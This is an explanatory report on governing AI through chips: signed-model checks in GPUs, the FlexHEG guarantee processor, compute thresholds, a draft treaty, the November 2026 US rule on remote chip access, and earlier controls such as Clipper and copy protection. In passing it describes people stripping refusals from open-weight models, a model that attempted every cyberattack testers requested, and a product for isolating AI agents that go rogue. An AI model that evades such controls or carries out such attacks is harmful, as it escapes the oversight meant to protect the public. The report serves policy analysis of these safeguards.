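Attestation can help a company prove it has followed the rules, or let a cloud provider demand proof before renting out a machine, but it doesn't block anything by itself. Someone running an unrestricted model at home has no reason to provide that proof. The main technical obstacle is scale, since attestation has to cover all of the thousands of chips used in a large training run.

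The same technology can make monitoring harder. Some companies use it to assure customers that nobody at the company can read their conversations with an open-weight model. This protects customers' privacy but prevents the company from noticing abuse.

### The forum proposal for signed models

In 2026, the forum post *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* proposed that graphics processors refuse to load any model without a safety certificate. An approved body would examine the model and sign its hash. Before running the model, the chip would recompute the hash and check the signature.

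The author compares this to the certificates that websites use for secure connections, which confirm that a browser has reached the site named in the address bar. They don't show that the site's owner is honest, and fraudsters get them too. A model certificate would likewise prove only that a file was the one somebody had approved. The author admits that nobody yet knows how to establish that a model is safe.

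The post suggests instead checking that a model is the original version from its developer. This would stop copies that someone had modified to remove refusals. But it would let through an original model that was already dangerous, such as Kimi K3, which attempted every cyberattack testers asked for.

#### Where the check would go

The post proposes putting the check in CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its graphics processors. But a program loads a model by requesting memory and copying numbers into it, as a weather simulation does, and nothing in those requests identifies the numbers as a model. Nvidia could add the check to popular AI programs, but people could use other programs instead. To close that gap, the chip would have to reject either every unsigned program, including a physicist's simulation, or those that appear to be running neural networks.

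One commenter suggested putting the check in the hardware, as Apple does to stop its phones from running software it hasn't approved. The commenter also cited an expert who thought Nvidia's version had probably had little testing, while Apple's had held up for years. The author built a demonstration using a security feature of AMD's server processors because CUDA's code is secret, so the demonstration can't show that the check would work inside an Nvidia graphics processor.

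#### Who would keep the list

The post doesn't say who would issue the certificates. If Nvidia did, one company would decide which developers could reach most of the world's AI users. If the American government did, businesses elsewhere would depend on it for permission to use machines they had already bought. Several governments could share the job, but the slowest of them might then delay a model's approval.

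The approving body would also have many models to check. At one hour each, the 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in 2025 would take one person about 100 working years. A worst-case test takes far longer than an hour, so the body would probably approve the well-known models and leave the rest waiting.

#### The student's model

If a student downloads a certified model and trains it to write in her grandmother's dialect, the first training step changes the weights and invalidates the certificate. Exempting training from the certificate requirement wouldn't solve this. Every training step begins by running the model forward, so anyone could run a forbidden model and claim to be training it. The student would also need a new certificate to use the trained model.

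Applying the rule only to very powerful models, as the post suggests, would spare most students, but a chip can't measure how powerful a model is. It could count the weights, but according to research Ansari cites, models well below current thresholds can be dangerous, and lowering the thresholds to catch them would disrupt many harmless uses. A better answer might be a developer's licence that lets an identified person run unsigned models. But the student would then have to register to do her homework, and a criminal could register under a false name or borrow someone else's machine.

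The author considers Nvidia's lack of incentive a bigger problem than the technology, since the company would be restricting its own product. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that Nvidia might be able to sell to more countries if regulators could trust reports from its chips, or might use the checks to keep cheap gaming cards out of data centres, where its terms forbid them. Neither incentive would give the company much reason to inspect a student's model.

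### FlexHEG

The most flexible design is FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. David Dalrymple, a researcher at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, came up with the concept. A second chip, the guarantee processor, would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and could examine all data and instructions passing between them. A sealed, tamper-detecting enclosure would hold both chips. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys. Its owner or a regulator could also choose in advance to have it destroy the AI chip.

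The guarantee processor would run ordinary software, so its rules could change without new hardware. They could require a licence for training above a certain number of operations, or stop training if a model scored too high on a test of dangerous abilities. To keep the rules current, the device might have to install a signed update every three months. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists a reliable clock among the requirements, because an owner who could set the clock back could keep using expired rules.

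Petrie and colleagues suggest that a device that missed its update could fall back on a basic set of rules instead of stopping. Small groups of chips could run anything, and larger groups could run models and simulations that an authority had signed as safe. Only people doing other work on larger groups would need an operating licence. This would solve the student's problem, since her one or two chips would be exempt. Criminals using small groups of chips would be exempt too, but Petrie and colleagues think it is mostly futile to restrict small-scale computing because a determined person can always find unrestricted chips.

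FlexHEG would therefore do little about a dangerous model that anyone can already download and run on a few chips. It could do more about models that developers train on FlexHEG chips in future. The guarantee processor could encrypt the weights and let them run only on other approved devices with their safeguards in place. Hugging Face could have used such a model to investigate its break-in without sending the stolen passwords to an outside company, if the safeguards let investigators work. But nobody could freely study or alter the model, so it would not be open-weight.

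Petrie and colleagues accept that the guarantee processor couldn't tell whether someone looking for flaws in a computer system meant to fix them or exploit them. Dalrymple originally wanted the chips to enforce internationally agreed rules without telling any authority where they were or what they were doing. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least for early versions, because it would require perfect software and a perfect enclosure. Early devices would need physical inspections, and inspectors would need a register of owners and locations.

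### How ready the designs are

| Design | What it could restrict | New hardware | Ansari's rating | Chips already in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring licences | Training and inference, by amount of work | Protected meter, memory and brake | Needs research and development | New firmware might add a weak version |
| Link limits | Mainly large training runs | Built-in limits, probably with encrypted links | Speculative in chips, near-term in outside equipment | Unaffected unless the data centre's network is changed |
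| Remote attestation | Nothing alone, but can support rules for both | None for basic reports from recent chips, more to resist a hostile owner | Near-term for basic reports, otherwise needs research and development | Some data-centre chips can already give basic reports |
| Signed models | Inference, and training unless exempt | A check the owner can't bypass | Not rated separately | A software update might work if owners install it |
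| FlexHEG | Training and inference | Guarantee processor and sealed enclosure | Needs research and development | Seals, cameras and new firmware might give partial protection |

FlexHEG has taken longer than its supporters hoped. According to an August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a concerted effort could produce convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. An interim report from the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, describes work on a demonstration unit for under $5,000, though the unit was not meant to meet all the security requirements. In April 2026, Ansari still classed the design as having no working prototype.

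Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If work began in earnest in January 2027, the mechanisms would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Meanwhile, companies are buying large numbers of chips without them. Those chips would still work after the new ones appeared, and people who wanted to avoid the rules would have a reason to keep the old ones.

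*The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that governments track down existing stocks of AI chips and limit small buyers' direct purchases of new ones. Small buyers would instead rent computing from large data centres. New chips would also have to verify their location to work. These measures would narrow the gap, but a small laboratory could no longer own its AI chips.

#### How much tampering a chip must withstand

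A company trying to avoid licence fees will mostly look for mistakes in the software, which Ansari thinks existing security methods can in principle deal with. A well-funded criminal group could also attack the hardware, and a state could use a specialised laboratory. No design is likely to withstand a state that has the chip. Ansari therefore proposes the more modest standard that cheating should cost companies and criminals more than compliance, and that cheating by a state should leave traces inspectors can find.

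One advantage chips have over safeguards in a model's weights is that a physical attack on one chip leaves the others intact, whereas once someone removes a model's refusals, anyone can copy the result. Modifying thousands of chips one by one would be impractical even for a state. But a flaw in shared software, or a back door added at the factory, could affect all of them at once.

Stronger protection against tampering also causes more false alarms. If a data centre had 10,000 chips and each gave one false alarm every ten years, the operator would have to deal with almost three a day. Few operators would buy chips that destroyed themselves at each alarm.

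### The dispute over the H20

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips, and that American experts had claimed Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It published no evidence of a back door, and Nvidia denied that the chip had one.

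A few days later, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement against both back doors and kill switches. He argued that hackers and hostile governments could exploit any secret or built-in way to disable a chip if they discovered it. Hospitals, banks and air traffic control use the same kinds of chip. Reber did not object to monitoring software that customers choose to install and control.

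This is a strong objection to a secret switch, and to any switch that a single key can operate. It is weaker against an expiring licence that the buyer knows about, though a thief with the licensing authority's key could issue licences to anyone, and an attack on the authority's computers could stop renewals for everyone. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to reject kill switches, since foreign customers might turn to chips that the US government couldn't disable, while Chinese authorities wanted domestic companies to buy Chinese chips.

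In the newspaper column *'Kill switch'*, Sharma knows of no widely documented case in which Nvidia, AMD or Intel has admitted to remotely disabling a customer's chips over an export violation. In September 2026, however, Nvidia announced a product called Sentry. *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, 2026) describes it as able to isolate an AI agent within milliseconds if the agent crosses a security boundary. Isolating a misbehaving program is much less drastic than disabling the chip, but buyers will still want to know who can set the boundaries.

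FlexHEG's designers would make the design public to address fears of back doors. Any government or customer could read the guarantee processor's code and compile it to check that an update matched. Experts could take apart a sample of finished chips to see whether the factory had followed the design. The device would not send information without its owner's knowledge, and an update could require signatures from several governments, so that neither the United States nor China could change the rules alone.

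Openness would make it much harder to keep a back door hidden, but it would not limit what the governments could openly agree to. The original plan was for the hardware to reject any future update that weakened the owner's privacy, but Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could do this. They think the best way to preserve the plan's intent is to use FlexHEG only for verification, perhaps with commitments that owners accept voluntarily, and not to force updates. A chip set up this way could prove what it had run, but it would refuse to run a dangerous model only if its owner had agreed to a rule against it.

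## Can the rules reach large operations and leave small users alone?

The FlexHEG design would let small groups of chips run anything, and many other proposals also use a size threshold to try to spare ordinary people. Regulators can measure size by the compute used to train a model, the number of chips someone keeps together, or the amount of computing a customer rents. The Chip Security Act would instead exempt gaming cards because companies don't market them for data centres.

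None of these directly measures danger. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a way to pause dangerous AI development worldwide, supports a training threshold mainly because a regulator can apply it objectively and early, while tests of a model's abilities can't cover every risk.

### Fifty years on sixteen chips

A training threshold spares small users if their hardware would take far too long to reach it. Nvidia's H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but training software can't keep a chip fully busy. If it uses 40% of the chip's capacity, 16 H100s running for a year (about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) perform

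16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

They would need about 50 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

The time is shorter if the chips use 8-bit numbers, which they process twice as fast. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) assume 8-bit training at 50% of capacity, which they call realistic but optimistic.

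| Training compute | 16 H100s, 16-bit, 40% use | 16 H100s, 8-bit, 50% use |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | 6 months | 2½ months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years | 2 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 50 years | 20 years |

Even 20 years is far too long to be useful, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the EU's threshold is well beyond the reach of hobbyists and most university laboratories.

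Adapting an existing model, however, can take only a small number of chips. The biology fine-tuning described earlier requires about 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP for a model with 100 billion weights. Sixteen H100s could do that arithmetic in eight hours.

### The memory needed to run a model

Someone who wants to run a model needs enough memory to hold its weights. A very large open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1.4 terabytes if compressed to 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight. High-end gaming cards have 24 to 32 gigabytes each, so the model would need at least 44 of the 32-gigabyte cards or 59 of the 24-gigabyte ones. It wouldn't fit on 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes in total.

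The hardware needed to run the largest models protects against their casual misuse even without a rule. It is less of an obstacle to a patient user, who can keep most of the weights in ordinary computer memory or on a disk and wait much longer for each answer. Anyone with a credit card and a moderate budget can also rent 18 H100s.

A 32-gigabyte card can easily hold a model with 40 billion weights, which takes up 20 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. The protection therefore lasts only until a model of that size has the dangerous ability.

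### Why thresholds wear down

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training compute. *The Closing Window* gives estimates of the yearly reduction that range from 3-fold to 60-fold. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* puts it at about 6-fold. The highest estimate comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a forum analysis of how much compute it takes to match an earlier model's ability.

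Suppose a model needs 10²⁵ FLOP to train today. For sixteen H100s to train an equally capable one in a year, the requirement would have to fall fiftyfold, to 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The estimates give very different dates for this. It would take about three and a half years if the requirement fell by a factor of 3 each year, a little over two years at a factor of 6, and about one year at a factor of 60. Nobody knows whether any of these rates will continue.

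A regulator could keep lowering the threshold to match. The European Commission can change the EU's figure without a new law, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends similar powers for other regulators. But a falling threshold eventually reaches ordinary people. By BIS's measure of processing performance, an RTX 4090 gaming card equals about a third of an H100. A limit of 16 H100s that had to fall by a factor of 3 each year would drop to about five H100s after one year and to a single RTX 4090 after three and a half. *The Closing Window* accepts that limits on computing would probably become unworkable if one consumer card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

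Hardware limits are unlikely to stop this decline, because researchers can look for better methods on fairly modest machines. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that only very tight caps on computing would slow such research dramatically.

#### Ability that the training total misses

A model's training compute can also understate what it can do. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a leading model while staying below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge an existing model, or use more compute at inference, when the model answers. A rule can cover the first three by adding up the compute behind every component, if the developer knows it. The fourth uses the extra compute after training, so a training count misses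 it, and *Beyond Training* found no existing threshold that places any duty on inference.

Distillation also separates what a model can do from the size of the original training run, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out, and makes it easier to run capable models on private hardware. The paper recommends including inference in any measure of a model's power. That makes sense for a company that serves its own model, but the developer of an open-weight model can't know how long other people will run it on a problem.

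Limits on rented computing become less effective over time for much the same reasons. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a search for software flaws that costs $10,000 today would cost $1,000 to $2,000 next year, so a customer could do the same work with a much smaller order.

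#### Many small sites

A developer might avoid a limit on chip clusters by spreading one training run over many sites, each below the limit. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that a 10²⁵ FLOP run spread over slow connections would be feasible but cost about three times as much as in one place. The total would be tens of millions of dollars, which is too much for hobbyists but affordable for a state or a large company, the operators that a cluster limit is supposed to catch.

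#### Small specialised models

Some dangerous abilities may not need a large general-purpose model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 accordingly set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models but only 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Sixteen H100s can perform 10²³ operations in six months, so the lower threshold could easily cover a university laboratory designing vaccines. A higher threshold would exempt the laboratory but also miss a dangerous model trained with the same amount of compute. Regulators would need to look at the training data and purpose of these biological models as well as their compute.

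### When frontier ability reaches a gaming card

According to a copy of Epoch AI's analysis on Longterm Wiki, the best models' abilities take an estimated 6 to 12 months to reach a single top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500. The estimate covers open models with up to about 40 billion weights and uses general benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* repeats the finding that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year.

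The real lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. The estimate also dates from 2025, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought large jumps in cyber ability. If it applied to cyber skills, a gaming card would be able to run a model like Mythos Preview between October 2026 and April 2027, which seems too soon. In October, even GLM-5.3, which is too big for a gaming card, only matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, and smaller models are probably further behind.

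Some newer evidence covers simpler tasks. In *Gemma 4 vs GPT-4o*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz claims that a free Google model small enough to run on a phone matched GPT-4o 23 months after GPT-4o's release. He relies on one test of short programming exercises, HumanEval, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether a model on a phone could plan an attack on a company network.

Still, a delay of one or two years is short compared with the life of a graphics card. A rule that exempts a gaming card because of what it can run today will also exempt the same card when it can run much more capable models.

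### The draft treaty

The strictest detailed proposal is a draft treaty by Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute campaigns against building "superintelligence", or AI far more capable than humans, because it expects this would cause human extinction. The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, and Scher and his colleagues treat preventing misuse as an added benefit. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries, and either could veto decisions by the coalition's technical body.

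The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the treaty would have banned that run. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only training methods on an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission.

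For models that already exist, the treaty would ban further training above 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP, many of them with public weights. They accept that governments can't stop people from using these models and aim only to prevent large modifications.

#### Finding the chips that people already have

Any group of chips with more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Chips in different places would count as one group if they worked together over a network. A run spread over many small sites would therefore break the rules, though inspectors would still have to find it.

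Governments would have 120 days to locate and register existing clusters. They could use sales records, power consumption, interviews with data-centre technicians, and whistleblowers. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored data centre and use them remotely. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction.

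Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Their limit of 16 chips is therefore already hard to enforce, yet they say it might have to fall to eight.

They argue, correctly, that nobody would cross the limit by accident with a few old games consoles, but 48 RTX 4090s would be enough. The draft's definition of AI chips can include hardware made for other purposes if it can be effectively repurposed for AI, so an animation studio or a large gaming café with 48 of these cards in one building might have a covered cluster. The studio could perhaps use remote hardware instead, but this would be much harder for the café because its customers need the picture to respond immediately.

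#### Objections

The most obvious objection to such a treaty is that no government is about to sign it. Scher and colleagues agree, and propose starting with less demanding steps that could lead to the full agreement.

Another objection is that the treaty would give governments dangerous powers to register chips, inspect training data and question researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, since a few people in control of a superintelligence could hold unprecedented power. This reply is persuasive only to someone who thinks superintelligence is a realistic prospect. The same powers seem disproportionate if the worry is ransomware.

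The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training, distributed training and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but they see no way to keep the thresholds useful without them. If training keeps getting three times as efficient each year, they expect consumer computers to become dangerous eventually, and they consider monitoring those computers morally undesirable. They would rather restrict the thousands or tens of thousands of specialists who can advance the field.

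This position is consistent, and it shows that a lasting exemption for small users would require stopping the research that makes small machines more capable. A country would then have to police what scientists publish, and in the United States that would raise First Amendment problems at least as serious as those over model weights.

The treaty would do much less about models that people have already downloaded. Its limit on further training is more than 500 times the compute needed for the biology fine-tuning described above. Even the 10²² level, where monitoring begins, is 55 times that amount. People could also keep running existing models on small clusters without supervision. Scher and colleagues want to stop training before a model exists that could cause catastrophic harm just by running, partly because governments would then need controls on inference too, and these would be more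 invasive.

### Identity checks on people who rent chips

Someone who rents computing power has to deal with a company that can ask questions. Under know-your-customer checks, cloud providers would have to establish who their large customers are, much as banks do. Ansari describes checks that cover a customer's owners, key staff and stated purpose.

Ansari discusses a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which a provider would add up each customer's chip-hours, which it already records for billing, and set warnings at certain fractions of a regulatory threshold. The provider would not look at the customer's data or code. A student who rented one chip for a weekend would stay far below the lowest warning level.

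A customer who wants to avoid attention can divide the work among several providers, each of which sees only a small account. Regulators could close this gap with a shared register, but it would list every large customer's accounts in one place, which would make it useful to a foreign intelligence service that stole it.

Biden's 2023 executive order called for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud providers. It also set a reporting threshold for clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, about the capacity of 100,000 H100s working on 16-bit numbers. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

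### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Trump administration's own rule has a much lower threshold. Since October 2023, US rules had barred companies from exporting advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. It was unclear whether a Chinese company could rent chips in those countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, as data centres there served Chinese customers. BIS (2026) said the new rule was meant to stop companies from getting round limits on physical shipments by renting chips.

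The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence if a supplier knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of those places. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s, which is consistent with the H100's TPP of 15,824.

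At 40% use, that many H100s would take a little over a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule therefore limits how quickly Chinese companies can train leading models, but still allows a good deal of training. It restricts running models even less, since a customer just below the threshold could run about 40 copies of the 2.8-trillion-weight model at once.

#### Who has to be identified

The June order to Anthropic depended on each user's nationality, but the November rule depends on where a company and its parent are based. A provider can check a company's location far more easily, and it doesn't have to ask individual users, such as a Chinese student in Singapore, for a passport.

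The required checks are still extensive. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects suppliers to keep records of a data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule extends beyond the direct customer. If a Singaporean firm rents chips to train a model for a company in Beijing, the data centre has to find out about the company in Beijing.

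WilmerHale explains that BIS presumes a supplier knows of a violation if the data centre won't or can't provide enough information. The supplier therefore has a strong reason to refuse the sale, even if the data centre is only protecting its clients' confidentiality.

The threshold may not spare small business customers from these questions. WilmerHale describes it as a total for all the restricted companies that a data centre serves, while Katten describes it as an amount provided to one such company. If WilmerHale is right, 95 Chinese start-ups with eight H100s each would together exceed the limit. The data centre would then have to identify even its small customers to calculate the total.

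Data centres that share resources and workloads as a single system also count together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators to consider separating the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest. Unconnected providers don't count together, so a customer could still rent a small amount of computing from each.

The rule also covers chips already installed. If a data centre in Malaysia bought its chips to serve local banks and later rents them to a Chinese developer, the change of use can require a licence. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

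#### What privacy is lost

Ordinary people lose little privacy under the November rule. It doesn't require anyone to read prompts or inspect models, and it doesn't apply to someone who runs a downloaded model at home. Companies lose more, because a chip supplier may learn who owns a data centre's customers and whom those customers serve. Some of that information could be valuable to competitors.

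One exemption could require providers to inspect their customers' work. A data centre can serve restricted companies without a licence if they use the computing only for systems that recommend products or content, such as those that rank items in an online shop, and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The same chips could train a language model, so a provider must either believe the customer or examine the work. This problem would be much worse under a rule that depended on whether each customer was running a dangerous model, because the provider would have to look at what hospitals, journalists and law firms were using the chips for instead of only counting chip-hours.

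#### Doubts about the law

BIS claims that renting chips to Chinese companies could already violate its 2023 rule in some cases, for example if a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing. It wants companies that broke that rule to report themselves. Many of them had relied on BIS's earlier advice that providing computing power was a service outside export controls, so they would be admitting to something they had good reason to think was legal.

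Congress may settle the question of authority. Eastland reports that the defence package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which has provisions against Chinese AI firms remotely using advanced chips abroad. Nvidia says it is applying the new rule and supports a law that would give the rule explicit authority, according to CBS News.

### New models and published models

A threshold for new frontier models can rise over time. Ansari cites research showing that the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, and an expert recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. Sixteen H100s would need about 500 years to reach that level, so small users would be even further below the threshold. The few developers above it would still be easy to find.

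A compute threshold for a particular danger has to fall over time, because the compute needed for any fixed ability keeps falling. If regulators instead raise the threshold to follow the leading developers, they will stop checking new models that are as dangerous as last year's best. But lowering it to catch those models will gradually bring universities, studios and eventually people with gaming graphics cards under the rules.

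Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends combining training thresholds with identity checks in the cloud and limits on what people can ask models to do. An adversary would find it much harder to get round all three. This is good advice for closed models and rented chips, but someone who runs an open-weight model on their own graphics card doesn't encounter any of these controls.

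Compute thresholds work best before a new frontier model is released, when they can identify the few developers whose models need testing. Once a model is published, they can at most delay misuse by people who need a large cluster to run it, and only until a smaller model can do the same thing. Fine-tuning needs so little compute that any threshold low enough to catch it would also cover university laboratories.

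## What happened when earlier rules restricted general-purpose machines?

Governments and companies tried to stop other general-purpose machines from doing particular things long before anyone proposed chips that check AI models. In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a 2011 talk at a hackers' conference in Berlin, the novelist and campaigner Cory Doctorow argued that such attempts don't work and leave owners with machines that watch or disobey them.

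### Every program but one

Doctorow thinks lawmakers can usually make good technical rules without being engineers. If hands-free phones make driving dangerous, a government can ban them from cars, and a car without one is still a car. But nobody would ask for a wheel that works for everyone except bank robbers, because people can see that no one knows how to make one. Doctorow argues that a computer is like the wheel, even though its programs seem to be features a manufacturer could leave out, like the phone in a car.

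Engineers can only approximate a computer that runs every program except one. They do this by adding software to an ordinary computer to detect and stop the forbidden program. An owner who wants to run the program will try to delete that software, so its makers have to hide it or lock it in place. Doctorow calls the result a computer with spyware. When people get around the first rule, lawmakers decide that it didn't go far enough and write another.

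A proof published by the mathematician Henry Rice in 1953 supports part of this. It showed that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given behaviour. But a filter could miss some programs and still catch most copies of one well-known program. Manufacturers can also block every program they have not approved, as games console makers do, sometimes successfully for years. Doctorow regards such a console as a complete computer that its maker has locked against its owner.

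He therefore claims both that the restriction won't prevent what it is meant to prevent and that it will make the machine work against its owner. The second claim could be true even of a restriction that works.

Doctorow didn't deny that computers will be dangerous, and said that some future programs would "even freak me out". The talk's abstract, on Singularity Weblog's *Copyright Was Just The Beginning*, includes a call for ways to reduce the harm without spyware. He turned the talk into an article, *Lockdown*, in 2012. Beckedahl quoted a passage on the German site Netzpolitik in which Doctorow asks that owners be able to see what their devices are running and stop it.

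### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls. The US government feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and persuaded the company to replace the encryption with a chip, known as Clipper, that let the government decrypt calls. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, tells the story in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). AT&T agreed partly because the government promised to buy many of the new devices, which cost over $1,000 each. No law required anyone else to use the chip.

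At the start of a call, each Clipper chip sent a block of data containing the call's key, encrypted with another key that the government held. The chip at the other end would not decode the call until it received a valid block. In 1994 Blaze found that the validity check was only 16 bits long, so it had 65,536 possible values, few enough for a computer of the time to search. Someone could therefore have used the chip's strong encryption while sending a block that passed the check but was useless to a wiretapper.

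NIST (1994), the US standards agency, replied that the technology had met its basic design objective and that private use was voluntary. Voluntary use was a bigger weakness than the flaw Blaze had found, since a criminal could buy another product. Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without the flaw. It required special hardware just as ordinary software was becoming able to encrypt calls at almost no cost, and the government's store of keys would have attracted spies.

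AT&T was the only company to build a full product around the Clipper chip, an encryption chip to which the government held a key. The government had given up on such schemes by the end of the 1990s. Few people were burdened because few bought the device, though AT&T had recalled its original version, which had no government key.

The police seem to have managed without Clipper, at least at first. Blaze cites the official wiretap count for 2010, when investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 cases and got the evidence anyway. Much more everyday communication is encrypted now, so this is weak evidence about the present.

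### Encryption exports

Clipper's main selling point was that companies could export it freely. Other strong encryption counted as a munition, and sending it abroad required a State Department licence. The rules applied to American companies and anyone who posted encryption software on the internet, but Americans could use any encryption within the United States.

For much of the 1990s, weak encryption, typically with 40-bit keys, was the only kind companies could easily get permission to export. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995, a French student, Damien Doligez, used his institute's computers to find the key to a test message from the Netscape browser in about eight days. The 128-bit keys in Netscape's American version had 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values.

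The controls restrained American companies. Blaze says the threat of prosecution was enough to keep strong encryption out of many products and standards. But programmers outside the United States could write their own encryption software from published mathematics, and copies of American programs spread abroad. Around 2000, after the court cases over source code, the government stopped requiring companies to get a special licence to export mass-market products with strong encryption.

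The policy weakened security for ordinary users, some of whom remained vulnerable after it ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could force many websites and browsers to fall back on weak export-era keys, because programmers had never removed support for them.

### Copy protection and section 1201

Anyone who sells a film on a disc wants buyers to watch it but not copy it. The seller can encrypt the film, but the player needs the key to play it, so the buyer has both the encrypted film and the key. According to Doctorow, the seller then has to stop buyers from saving the decrypted film, finding the key, and sharing the film, the key, or instructions for finding the key.

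Companies sought legal protection for their digital locks. After a United Nations treaty in 1996, Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in 1998. Section 1201 forbids breaking a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work and supplying tools to do so. It applies to machine owners and toolmakers, even if the owner wants to do something that copyright law otherwise allows.

A program that unlocked DVDs appeared on the internet in 1999. A US appeals court upheld an order against a magazine that had posted it, but the program remained easy to find elsewhere. Section 1201 probably kept such tools out of ordinary shops. Locks may discourage casual copying, but they can't keep a popular film from people who want a free copy, because one person can unlock it and share copies.

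Honest customers had more trouble. Doctorow's best example is Sony, which put out 6 million music CDs with software that secretly installed itself on buyers' computers, blocked copying and hid its own files. Section 1201 also came to apply to much more than films once manufacturers put software in all kinds of products. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. One in 2015 let American farmers access the software in their own tractors to repair them, but it didn't allow anyone to sell them the tools for doing so.

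### Banknotes

In 2002 the computer scientist Markus Kuhn found that a colour copier would not copy euro notes because it detected a pattern of five small rings, which central banks print repeatedly on many currencies. In 2003 Adobe added a different detector, supplied by a group of central banks, to its image editor Photoshop.

The copier makers and Adobe added banknote detectors voluntarily. Some free image editors never did, and a professional forger with a printing press doesn't need a copier. The number of forgeries the detectors have prevented is hard to estimate because central banks were also adding holograms and special inks. But the detectors have been in use for more than twenty years, and they make forgery less tempting for someone who happens to have a good copier.

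Most owners never notice the restriction on reproducing banknotes, but it can annoy designers who need a picture of money for a lawful purpose. US law, for example, allows colour illustrations of banknotes that are one-sided and much smaller or larger than the originals.

Doctorow's first claim fits this case poorly, but his second fits it better. Many colour laser printers also add tiny yellow dots to each page that can identify the machine. Most owners did not know about the dots until the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, decoded one manufacturer's in 2005.

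### Nvidia's mining limiter

In early 2021 gamers struggled to find new graphics cards, partly because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency they could earn by running calculations. Nvidia designed its RTX 3060 card to run at about half speed when it detected Ethereum mining, and later added the limiter to other cards. It also sold separate cards for miners.

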